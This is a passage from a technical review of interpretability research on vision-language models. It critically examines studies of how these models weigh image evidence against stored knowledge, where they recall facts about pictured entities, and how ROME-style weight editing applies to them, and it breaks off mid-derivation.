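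To control which answer wins, they computed a steering vector for each layer $l$. This is the average difference between the last token's states under the two questions, with the same recolored images:

$$S^l = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i^{l,\text{this}} - h_i^{l,\text{most}}\right)$$

Adding the vector to the last token in four consecutive layers changed 90 to 94% of answers from the usual color to the color shown. Adding the opposite vector in four to eight layers changed 46 to 57% of answers back to the usual color. The effective layers were in the middle or later part of each backbone, such as layers 16 to 19 in LLaVA-NeXT.

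### Do wrong answers start from weaker evidence?

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied the rarer mistake, in which a model calls the blue banana yellow. They tested ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used the logit lens at the last token to find the layer from which the color in the image stays ahead of the usual color. On average, this crossover came at 36% of the backbone's depth in Janus-Pro and at 71% in Qwen2-VL-7B, with the other models in between. For size, the crossover came at 45 to 70%, but these results are less reliable because when the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger, the models' choices agreed with the original results only about half the time.

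Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then compared successes with failures. For each object, they measured the distance between the model's states for the recolored photograph and for the original, three quarters of the way to the crossover. The average distance in successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance in failures, depending on the model. Linear classifiers applied to early layers also had about the same confidence in both groups. They conclude that the models encode the blue in either case and that failures arise during selection between the answers.

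The conclusion depends on which cases count as failures, and many of the cases counted as failures probably weren't. The researchers compared the final logits of the two colors but didn't check which color the model generated. By the logit comparison, InternVL2-8B followed the image in 58% of cases, but in a later experiment on 293 of the images, it generated the right color 83.6% of the time. If those images are typical, well over half of its supposed failures were correct answers, which would help explain why the model encoded the color just as strongly in those failures.

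The first generated word may explain the discrepancy. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the color in the image ranked between 69th and 559th among the possible next tokens, so these models were probably about to start with a word like "The". The order of "blue" and "yellow" that far down the list is weak evidence of which one will appear later in the sentence.

The evidence on encoding has other weaknesses. A large distance between two states shows that recoloring changed the state, but the change may not be a usable representation of blue. The researchers suggest classifiers trained on specific attributes as a more targeted test, so the classifiers they used may only have separated recolored photographs from originals. They also report that the final gap between the two logits predicts a model's success rate (a correlation of 0.847 across seven models), while encoding strength does not. But they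 define success as a gap in the image's favor, so a strong correlation is almost inevitable.

### Patching a yellow banana into a blue one

To test causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied states from a run on the ordinary yellow banana into a run on the blue one, just before the crossover. They patched 100 color cases in each of nine models and counted how often the answer changed from the color shown to the usual color. The table lists the models in order of crossover depth.

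| Model | Crossover (% of depth) | All tokens patched (% changed) | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only | Visual tokens' share of the full effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 36 | 82 | 83 | 0 | 101 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37 | 72 | 72 | 2 | 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 40 | 60 | 58 | 0 | 97 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42 | 78 | 77 | 1 | 99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52 | 73 | 73 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 84 | 84 | 0 | 100 |
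| LLaVA-OneVision | 60 | 68 | 67 | 0 | 99 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66 | 63 | 51 | 1 | 81 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71 | 82 | 57 | 0 | 70 |

The 60 to 84% for all tokens just reflects the yellow-banana run, as it would with any whole-layer patch. The researchers also stress that no patch changed an answer from the usual color to the one shown, and they take this as evidence that the effect runs in one direction. But the copied states came from a photograph of a yellow banana, so they could hardly have supplied "blue".

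Another problem with using the yellow banana as the source is that its color matches stored knowledge, so if the patched model outputs "yellow", the patch may only have carried over the color in the source photograph. If the source were a green banana, "green" would mean that the patch had carried over the photograph's color, while "yellow" would mean that it had made the model rely more on stored knowledge.

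In seven of the nine models, patching the visual tokens alone had nearly the full effect, so the color information was still in those tokens at this depth and had not yet reached the last token. In about a quarter of Qwen2-VL-7B's cases, patching all tokens changed the answer, but patching only the visual tokens or only the text tokens did not. Some information about the color had evidently reached the text tokens by this depth, but not enough to determine the answer.

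Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the full effect in the three largest models to their size, but patching depth explains it at least as well. The two models with the smallest shares have the latest crossovers, so the researchers patched them deepest, after more information had moved into the text. All the models with a crossover at 60% or earlier have a share of at least 97%, and four of them are small.

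Patching only the last token changed 0 to 1% of answers. The researchers conclude that this standard technique from text-only models fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens. The choice of layer is a simpler explanation. In the three models for which they report the layer, they patched layers 12, 19 and 18, just before the average crossovers at 13.5, 21.2 and 19.8. At that depth, the last token doesn't yet favor the color shown, and later layers can still get "blue" from the unpatched visual tokens. We would expect this if the answer takes the direct pathway.

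### Where last-token patching works

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) checks this directly with last-token patching between recolored and original photographs, using the same question for both. In all five of its models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families, most of the restoration built up over a window of 7 to 16 layers that began at 52 to 76% of the network's depth. The null result of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore applies only to the layers they patched.

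In their main experiment, Lietzow and colleagues kept the recolored image and changed the question from "What color is this strawberry here?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?" For each model, they used only the images for which it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467. The windows again began at 52 to 76% of the model's depth. Copying states from the "here" run into the "usually" run also began to change most answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying in the other direction.

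The researchers then scored each attention head by how far transferring its output from one run to the other also transferred the answer. Only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads stood out. Some of these shift attention between image and text, while others, in the late layers, add the answer word to the last token's state. Switching off the heads that promote the answer changed 68 to 96% of the "usually" answers to the color shown, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the "here" answers to the usual color. The researchers conclude that models follow the image by default and need these heads to override it.

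The way they found the heads favors this result. Heads that respond to the word "usually" carry out the instruction to ignore the image, so removing them should mainly affect answers that depend on that instruction. As a check, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with the question fixed and the image changed. The table shows how many answers changed when they switched off the promoting heads from each search.

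| Model | Heads found by changing the question: "usually" / "here" answers changed (%) | Heads found by changing the image: "usually" / "here" answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 / 2.4 | 0.5 / 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 / 0.8 | 35.7 / 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 / 1.7 | 25.7 / 1.8 |

They see support for the same conclusion, because even 40.6% is well below 68%. But the second search shows the reverse pattern in the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, where removing the heads mostly damages the answers that follow the image. In these models, both kinds of answer apparently depend on particular heads. Reading the color from the image seems harder to disrupt, perhaps because more components are involved, but the original contrast exaggerates the difference.

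The heads aren't specific to color. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the first search on odd scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, and found most of the same promoting heads. Each model had 17 to 33 usable images. Switching off the new set of heads changed 38 to 59% of the answers based on stored knowledge and 4 to 14% of those based on the image.

### One direction between image and stored knowledge

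*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Its benchmark has 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge about surroundings, color, number, size or weight. A model passes an example only if it prefers the answer shown in the image when told to consider only the image, and the usual answer when told to ignore the image. Guessing would give 25%, but the models averaged 14.7% because they often prefer the same answer whatever the instruction. They lean toward the image for color and size, and toward stored knowledge for surroundings, number and weight.

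The untuned models passed too few examples for patching, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on the questions about surroundings, which raised the average to 52.7%. They then patched the tuned models by keeping the image, swapping the instruction, and copying the last token's attention outputs over a range of layers. In all six models, patching a band of at most 12 layers in the middle to upper part of the network was enough to change the answer. Like the main experiment of Lietzow and colleagues, this locates where an instruction takes effect, which may differ from where the conflict is resolved without one.

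They also looked for a single direction in the last token's state that represents this choice. With $u$ as a learned vector of length 1, they replaced the state's component along $u$ with a constant $c$:

$$\tilde h = (I - uu^{\top})\,h + c\,u$$

One value of $c$ steers the model toward the image and another toward stored knowledge. Steering the untuned models this way, without any instruction, raised the average from 14.7% to 37.7%, and every model improved. Random directions at the same layers lowered it to 5.9%, so the gain depends on the learned direction. Because the researchers trained that direction for this purpose, the result shows that the choice can be controlled along a single direction, but not that the models normally use that direction to make it.

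### Failures of perception and failures of use

Li and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that the image's content survives in the backbone. They trained an image generator to redraw ordinary photographs from the visual tokens of the backbone's last layer, then gave it the tokens for images of animals with the wrong number of legs. The three models they used answered almost every question about these images incorrectly. Yet two people who counted the legs in the redrawn pictures found the altered number in 93 to 98% of them. The generator had never seen such animals in training, so the altered number must have come from the tokens.

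A picture of a five-legged horse can be redrawn without counting its legs, though. The backbone may preserve the shape of every leg through its last layer without ever computing that there are five. The model would then fail because it has no "five" to compete with "four", not because the vision encoder lost information or the model favored stored knowledge.

The comparison with text suggests that this happens often. Li and colleagues also gave the models each contradiction as a written sentence. After fine-tuning, the models followed the sentence in 93.3% of cases but the image in only 62.5%, while they were about equally good at ignoring either one. Setting the learned direction to favor the image raised the share of cases in which the models followed it only from 45.7% to 54.7%. If the models had the right answer ready and merely preferred the wrong one, we would expect a larger gain.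 The sentence states the answer outright and the image doesn't, which makes the comparison slightly uneven but also lets it separate reading an answer from choosing it.

For color, there is a strong case that some errors come from using the image in place of stored knowledge, even when the model has both. Suppose a model answers "blue" when asked the color of a blue strawberry in a picture, and "red" when shown an ordinary strawberry and asked what color most strawberries are. It has detected the unusual color and has stored the usual one. If it then answers that most strawberries are blue when shown the blue one, it has used the picture instead of the stored fact.

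The opposite mistake, in which a model calls a blue banana yellow, remains unexplained. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could correct some errors by adding a steering vector to all tokens in an early layer, but the best settings gave a net gain of only 4 to 11 correct answers on 293 images. A better test would start with images for which the model generates "yellow" when the question names the banana, then ask "What color is the object?" instead. In a LLaVA-type model, the visual tokens would be identical in both runs. If the answer changed to "blue", those tokens must have contained usable information about the blue color, and patching between the two runs could show where the word "banana" overrides it.

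## Where vision-language models recall facts

To answer "Which city is this building in?" about a photograph of the Space Needle, a model has to recognise the building and then recall its city. The photograph agrees with what the model learned from text, unlike a picture of a blue banana, but the model still needs that stored knowledge. In a text prompt, the name "Space Needle" already identifies the building, and Meng and colleagues traced the recall to middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name. When the question is about a photograph, the closest counterparts to that token are the visual tokens that show the building and the words "this building", and the model may not recall facts at either of them the way it does at a name.

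A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it misidentified the subject or because it recalled the wrong fact, and the answer alone doesn't show which. For example, a model that mistakes the Space Needle for the CN Tower and says it is in Toronto has recalled the CN Tower's location correctly. Researchers studying recall therefore usually ask the model to name the subject first and exclude the images it misidentifies.

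### Early layers in LLaVA and multimodal Phi-2

Basu and colleagues traced factual recall in LLaVA-7B and multimodal Phi-2. They describe each question by the constraints its answer must satisfy. A visual constraint is a phrase that refers to something in the image, such as "this director" in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006". A textual constraint is a condition stated in words, such as "2006" in the same question.

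Their dataset, VQA-Constraints, has 9,700 questions with only a visual constraint and 650 with both kinds, according to the paper, but the three sources it lists for the first kind add up to only about 7,700. About 5,000 of these come from OK-VQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions about photographs, and 1,500 ask about film directors. The rest are Meng and colleagues' factual prompts, reworded to refer to a picture. Answering "This building is located in which city?" requires a fact about one particular building, but some OK-VQA questions, such as "What flavor is this pastry?", depend mostly on looking closely at the image.

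Basu and colleagues corrupted each question by replacing the phrase that refers to the image, then restored MLP or attention outputs. They ran the same method on LLaVA's text-only counterpart, using the factual prompts in their original wording.

| Model and question | MLP layers with a strong effect | Smallest window that showed an effect |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, visual constraint | 1–4 | 1 layer |
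| Text-only counterpart, subject named | 4–7 | 5 layers |
| LLaVA-7B, restored at the textual constraint of a question with both | Early and middle | 6 layers |

Tracing a window of three layers in LLaVA gave more consistent results than tracing a single layer. Self-attention in the early layers also had an effect, though it was weaker when single layers were traced. Individual traces of multimodal Phi-2 showed the same early pattern. Basu and colleagues conclude that models with image input retrieve facts from earlier layers than text-only models do, and need less of their stored memory to do so.

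The difference in depth is smaller than the labels "early" and "middle" imply. Layers 4 to 7 are in the first quarter of the text-only model's 32 layers, whereas the peak in GPT-2 XL was about a third of the way through. The ranges for the text-only and vision-language models also meet at layer 4, and the windows differ. Using the same window in both models would show how much of the three-layer shift remains.

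Window size is also a doubtful measure of how much memory a question requires. When a question has two constraints, the corrupted run can contain a wrong phrase for each. Restoring the output at "2006" then leaves "this director" corrupted, so a larger window may be needed just because the second phrase is still wrong.

### A stored fact or the meaning of a phrase

The larger problem is that the method changes only the words, not the image, so it can't measure effects at the visual tokens. Even if MLPs there retrieved "Seattle", the trace would not show it.

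The clean run contains "this building" where the corrupted run contains "Taj Mahal". An early MLP's output depends heavily on the word at its position, so restoring that output brings back the meaning of "building". Later layers can then connect the phrase to the photograph and recall the city. The trace would peak in layers 1 to 4 even if the model recalled "Seattle" in layer 15, so the peak may show where the model identifies what "this building" refers to.

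A question such as "What color is this building?" would help distinguish the two explanations. Answering it requires the same link between phrase and photograph, but no stored fact about the Space Needle. If restoring layers 1 to 4 recovered the color equally well, the early peak would not be specific to recall.

Experiments that change the image find the main effects in later layers. Golovanevsky and colleagues used pairs of photographs and found effects in middle-layer MLPs. Wang and colleagues edited single objects or attributes and place the main effects of MLPs and self-attention in layers 6 to 12. These results suggest that the early peak depends on changing the words. They don't show where models recall facts, because the color of a sofa is visible in the picture, and recognising that a person is riding a horse doesn't require knowing anything about that particular person.

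### Attention from the bottom of the image

Basu and colleagues also studied how information gets from the image to the phrase and from there to the last token. They measured attention contributions, which combine the attention one token pays to another with the vector it receives in return:

$$a_{ij}^{(l)} = \sum_{k} A_{ij}^{(l,k)} \left(h_j^{(l-1)} W_V^{(l,k)}\right) W_O^{(l,k)}$$

Here $A_{ij}^{(l,k)}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $k$ of layer $l$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The largest contributions from the image to the phrase came in LLaVA's first attention layer, from visual tokens 540 to 576. These tokens cover the bottom row of image patches and about half of the row above it. Basu and colleagues suggest that they summarise the image.

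The 37 visual tokens could not have collected a summary inside the backbone, because the first attention layer receives them straight from the connector, which processes each vector separately. Any summary would have to come from the vision encoder. These tokens are also the closest to the question, so their position alone might attract attention. A large contribution also doesn't mean the answer depends on it. LLaVA-1.5-7B did nearly as well when Palacios and colleagues blocked its text from attending to the image in the first six layers. Their benchmarks mostly don't test facts about particular entities, but the result makes it unlikely that the first attention layer is the main route. Replacing the 37 tokens with average visual tokens in the factual questions would directly test whether the answers depend on them.

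Attention contributions from the phrase to the last token were highest in layers 16 and 17, and were higher when LLaVA answered correctly. Basu and colleagues used the average over these two layers to predict whether an answer would be right. This gave an AUROC of 0.63, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The probability LLaVA gave to its own answer was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.76. The attention average is available earlier, halfway through the network, but its AUROC may be too high because Basu and colleagues chose the two layers using the same questions. This correlation doesn't show that these layers deliver the fact.

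### Accuracy with a name and with a picture

A vision-language model can answer a question about a named entity and recognise that entity in a picture, yet fail to answer the same question when given the picture instead of the name. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. Their dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two questions for each. They kept the entities a model could name and asked it each question twice, once with the entity's name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and once with its picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?").

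Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, used images from Wikipedia to run a similar test on 14 models. They also dropped images that the model misidentified, and continued until each model had answered 1,000 questions. Where a model had a separate text-only backbone, they asked that backbone the question with the name. The table shows a selection from both studies.

| Model | Study | Correct with the name (%) | Correct with the image (%) |
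|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Cohen and colleagues | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Venhoff and colleagues | 30 | 19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Venhoff and colleagues | 44 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | Cohen and colleagues | 65.6 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Venhoff and colleagues | 36 | 31 |
| Pixtral-12B | Venhoff and colleagues | 41 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | Cohen and colleagues | 47.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Venhoff and colleagues | 30 | 28 |
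| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Venhoff and colleagues | 49 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Venhoff and colleagues | 40 | 40 |

Accuracy was lower with the image in 11 of Venhoff and colleagues' 14 models, but several of these differences are only two to four points, close to the smallest that 1,000 questions can detect. The LLaVA models lost far more, and the retraining of their backbone could have contributed. Cohen and colleagues rule out retraining as the main cause by using the same vision-language model for both questions. In their test, LLaVA-1.5-7B still lost 39% of its accuracy, close to the 37% it lost in Venhoff and colleagues' test.

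Averages can also hide differences between categories. Qwen2-VL lost only 4.3 points overall, but 12.5 points on celebrities. For paintings it did 16.8 points better with the picture, probably because a painting offers clues for an informed guess. Photographs of people can offer such clues too. For example, a French team shirt suggests that a player speaks French, even if the model can't identify the player.

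### How late LLaVA needs the image to name someone

To look for the cause, Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify the subject of a picture and, at one layer, patched in all the visual tokens from a picture of another entity in place of the original ones. When they patched at any layer up to 14, the model always named the inserted entity, even when a company logo had replaced a basketball player. As they patched at later layers, its answer switched to the original entity at about layer 20 of 32. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, an 8-billion-parameter model with the same layout, the switch came at about layers 17 and 24.

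Blocking attention gave similar results. When the second half of the network's layers couldn't pass information from the image to the text, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer name entities, but blocking only the last third made little difference. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model uses many layers to recognize the entity and has few left to recall facts about it. They also noticed that models often named the person in the picture when asked for that person's spouse or parent. This would be expected if the identity reached the last token too late for further processing.

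Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the switch at layer 20 is only an upper limit. The question's tokens might receive an identity at layer 10 and replace it when different visual tokens appear at layer 14. To test whether the later visual processing is necessary, they froze the visual tokens by copying their states from an early layer into every layer up to about layer 20. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified more entities with each additional layer of processing before the freeze. When the visual tokens went through no processing in the backbone, one LLaVA-MORE model still identified over 30% of its entities and the other almost 50%.

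If late recognition causes the loss, the loss should be smaller for entities that a model can identify from early visual states. Cohen and colleagues grouped entities by whether the model could identify them at layer 5 and found that the loss was no smaller for those it could.

| LLaVA-MORE with | Entities | Correct with the name (%) | Correct with the image (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
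| CLIP encoder | Early | 44.2 | 26.0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP encoder | Late | 34.7 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| SigLIP encoder | Early | 41.7 | 23.4 | 18.3 |
| SigLIP encoder | Late | 33.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |

As a share of accuracy with the name, the loss is slightly smaller for early entities (41% against 44% with CLIP, and 44% against 50% with SigLIP), so the split probably makes little difference. This counts against the idea that the model runs out of layers, but the split may not measure when the model identifies an entity. Freezing stops the visual tokens from changing, while the question's tokens are still processed and can attend to the frozen tokens at any layer. An "early" entity is therefore one whose visual tokens contain enough information early on, but the model may not identify it until layer 18.

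### Identity after the recall layers

Venhoff and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Suppose a text-only model recalls "Seattle" through an MLP in layer 5. When the prompt contains the name "Space Needle", the last token of the name identifies the building by layer 3, so the MLP can add the city. With a photograph, the visual tokens might not identify the building until layer 15. By then, the layer 5 MLP has already processed a vector that didn't identify the building, and the network can't run that MLP again on the later vector. The model would recognise the building but not recall its city, unless a later layer could also supply the fact.

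They compared the layers involved by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what patching each site would do. They added noise to the tokens of the name or to the visual tokens, and scored each MLP and attention output by

$$a_l(t) = \left| \sum_d G_{l,d}(t)\left(H_{l,d}^{\text{clean}}(t) - H_{l,d}^{\text{corrupted}}(t)\right) \right|$$

where $H$ is the output at token $t$ and $G$ is the gradient of the difference between the clean and corrupted predictions. All the text-only models had two important sites, one in the early layers at the name and one in the middle to late layers at the last token. Three LLaVA models had only the site at the last token when the subject was an image. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little accuracy with images, had both.

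For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this contradicts Basu and colleagues' result, which pointed to early layers. The conflict makes sense if each method mainly detects the information that its corruption changes. Noise on the image leaves the words "this building" intact, so restoring the early layers at those words repairs almost nothing. This supports the suspicion that the early peak reflects the phrase.

The comparison between models is less secure. Venhoff and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 1 or 2 for the LLaVA models, to disturb every model's output by a similar amount. Stronger noise increases the difference between clean and corrupted states at the visual tokens, which could by itself produce a high early score. But Gemma also had the early site, with a multiplier of 2. The scores come from 100 questions that each model answered correctly, so the LLaVA models must have recalled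 those facts without the early site, and their backbones must be able to retrieve facts elsewhere.

Venhoff and colleagues also trained linear classifiers at each layer to identify the object in a picture from the question's tokens, using 50 ImageNet categories. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, it was high from the start. These results fit their explanation, although ImageNet categories are kinds of objects rather than particular landmarks. The classifiers also show only when the object's identity reaches the question's tokens, not when it forms in the visual tokens.

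### Giving LLaVA the missing MLP outputs

The patching test used 100 questions per model that the text-only model answered correctly and the LLaVA model did not. Venhoff and colleagues saved the text-only model's early MLP outputs at the tokens of the name and copied them into the LLaVA model's run on the photograph. The photograph has no position that matches the tokens of a name such as "Space Needle", so they used gradients to choose the position where the copied outputs should do most to produce the text-only model's answer.

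On average this corrected 35% of the answers. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%. Back-patching, which copies later states of the visual tokens into earlier layers, corrected 13%.

They take the 35% as strong causal evidence that the early MLP outputs are what the model lacks. The result does show that a LLaVA model can use these outputs when given them. But if early MLPs recall the city, their outputs already contain "Seattle", and the patch may simply supply the answer. The choice of position also favors this method. The text-only model's answer is the correct one on these questions, so the search picks the position where the patch most promotes the correct answer, while random positions are not selected this way. Copying the MLP outputs for a different landmark, and searching in the same way for its city, would show how easily the method can make the model give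 any answer.

It is also unclear which model the copied outputs came from. Venhoff and colleagues list Llama-2-chat as the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, but Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 on Vicuna. The two language models are closely related, and a mismatch would probably weaken the patch.

Back-patching tests timing more directly because it gives the early layers a more developed version of the image without adding anything from the text-only model. If the only problem were late recognition, back-patching should help considerably, but it did no better than random positions. This fits the small gains in factual recall that Nikankin and colleagues found with back-patching, which they attributed to processing at the question's tokens. Back-patching may also have failed to help because the visual tokens never take on the form of a name, even in later layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Venhoff and colleagues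 also copied from layers 6 to 16, where the identity may not yet be fully formed.

Two 2026 studies of text-only models also give reason to doubt that recall happens in a fixed band of layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that a subject's representation must pass through before the model can give a fact. These sets contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and no single range accounted for a given fact. If a model identifies the subject late, the identity might miss some of the layers that help with a fact but still pass through others, which could explain why LLaVA loses about a third of its answers rather than all of them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions that need several facts in a row and finds that a model doesn't always retrieve them in order from lower to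 higher layers. Information from a later step can be readable at the last token in shallow layers, so recall may begin before recognition is complete, although the effect of this early information on the answer is unclear.

### Faces and names in newer models

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the early-layer experiment with a changed image. They wanted to remove facts about individuals from a model, so they first traced where the model uses those facts. They swapped the photograph for one of another person when the question was "Where does this person live?" and swapped the name when it was "Where does Jane Doe live?" They then restored attention outputs, MLP outputs or hidden states for one group of tokens at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the full answer.

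In LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLPs mattered most in layers 0 to 5 at the name and in layers 7 to 12 at the visual tokens. For both names and images, attention mattered most at the last token in the middle to late layers. A name can therefore take effect almost immediately, several layers before a face. Venhoff and colleagues' explanation requires this order, but Basu and colleagues report the opposite, with the image version of a question using earlier layers than the text version.

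The newer models don't show the early band either. Ko and colleagues ranked the MLP layers by their effect on questions about images, leaving out layers 0 and 1, and kept the top quarter. These were layers 7 to 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and nine layers between 8 and 22 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. None of layers 2 to 4 was in the top quarter in these two models or in LLaVA. No one seems to have published a test of the early result on a newer model using Basu and colleagues' original method, phrase replacement.

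A layer can matter for an answer without storing the fact, so Ko and colleagues also copied weights from a fine-tuned LLaVA into the original model, starting at layer 0 and adding one layer at a time. The fine-tuning had taught LLaVA about the invented people in their dataset. Copying only the MLP weights restored about 80% of what copying both MLP and attention weights restored, while copying only the attention weights restored 58%. The gain per added MLP layer was largest in layers 8 to 15, which overlap with the traced layers.

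This is better evidence of storage than tracing alone, but it concerns facts that the model learned together with a face. Fine-tuning could have linked the face directly to the city, without using knowledge stored under a name. By contrast, the backbone probably learned the Space Needle's city from text long before it was trained on images. Ko and colleagues note that their curated profiles may give sharper patterns than people who appear all over the web. The experiment also conflicts with Venhoff and colleagues' traces of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which showed no important site at the visual tokens. The difference could come from using invented people or from using real photographs instead of noise. Repeating the image swap with famous landmarks in an unmodified model would largely resolve these questions.

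### Writing the name before the answer

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image by first writing the name of the entity shown. Once "Space Needle" is in the text, its tokens pass through every layer, starting with the first, so recall no longer depends on how early the visual tokens identify the building. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking models to describe the image, identify the entity and then answer. Accuracy with images rose from 28% to 43% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 36% to 48% in Pixtral-12B, while their text-only backbones gained 5 and 4 points from a similar prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37%, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one point, partly because its answers became less orderly.

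Current models often reason at length before they answer, and most of their errors come from misidentifying the pictured entity. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 1,257 questions about pictured entities to Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Another model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and classified 76.3% of the errors as mistaking the entity for a different one. The models answered 84.9% of the questions behind these misidentifications correctly when the question named the entity. Venhoff and Cohen and their colleagues had excluded this kind of error, so the results don't contradict theirs, but they do show that failed recall after correct recognition accounts for a minority of these models' mistakes.

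*GraphSeer* (2026) reports a gap in Qwen3.5-27B that looks like the older one. On two benchmarks, the model answered 6% and 11% of the questions correctly from a photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. But it could name the entity in only 35% and 47% of the photographs, and the accuracy figures include the photographs where it couldn't. Failed recognition could therefore account for the whole difference.

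Recognition can also involve recall. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had ended in a wrong name and inserted a distinguishing visual detail before the model's first guess, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting. This raised the share of correct names by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the image. The keys help only if the model can already associate them with Saint Peter. In another example, a model identifies a campus as Syracuse University because it recognises the Carrier Dome. The model retrieves a fact about a building before it names the subject of the question, and a trace limited to the photograph and the final answer would miss that step.

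## Whether ROME-style editing carries over

If a particular MLP layer stores the Space Needle's city, changing that layer's weights should change the city the model names. Meng and colleagues tested their tracing results for text-only models this way, using their editing method, ROME. Basu and colleagues did the same for LLaVA, where their traces had pointed to the MLPs in layers 1 to 4. Their editor, MultEdit, corrected several hundred wrong answers by changing a single early MLP layer, and they presented this as validation of the traces.

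A successful edit supports the causal tracing results only if the same edit works less well in layers where tracing showed little effect. The edit changes the model's stored information about the Space Needle only if the new answer also appears for other photographs of the building and for questions that name it.

### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

Each MLP in GPT-2 XL has two weight matrices. The first expands the vector at a token's position. After a nonlinear step, the second matrix, $W$, maps the result to the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the input to $W$ as a key and its output as a value. In their account, the key at "Needle" identifies the building, and $W$ maps that key to a value that carries "Seattle". The MLPs in LLaVA's backbone have three matrices, and the last one has the same role as $W$.

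A single matrix has to serve many keys at once. If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, then $WK$ should be close to $V$. To store a new fact, ROME looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that returns the new value $v_*$ exactly for the new key $k_*$ and otherwise disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

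The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing. $C$ is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. $C$ is large in directions that many keys share, so multiplying by its inverse moves the change away from those directions.

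ROME computes the key for "Space Needle" by placing the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the keys at the name's last token. It finds the value by searching for an MLP output at that token that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer, such as "Paris". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the edited model still describes the building as a tower.

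On a standard set of 10,000 factual questions, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before a ROME edit and 99.8% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited question is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact. Meng and colleagues relied more on a harder test with false facts, where ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and didn't change answers about other subjects. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of these layers can't show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

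### How MultEdit changes the matrix

MultEdit takes its key from a single run on the photograph and the question. It uses the input to $W$ at the last token of the phrase that refers to the image, such as "building" in "this building". It then searches for a value $z$ that makes the correct answer likely, without ROME's penalty for changing what the subject is. With $W_0$ as the original matrix, Basu and colleagues choose the new one by minimising

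$$\|Wk - z\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W_0\|^2$$

where the first term pulls the output toward the new value and the second keeps the weights close to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(Wk - z)k^{\top} + \lambda (W - W_0) = 0$$

Writing $W$ as $W_0 + D$ and collecting the terms in $D$ gives

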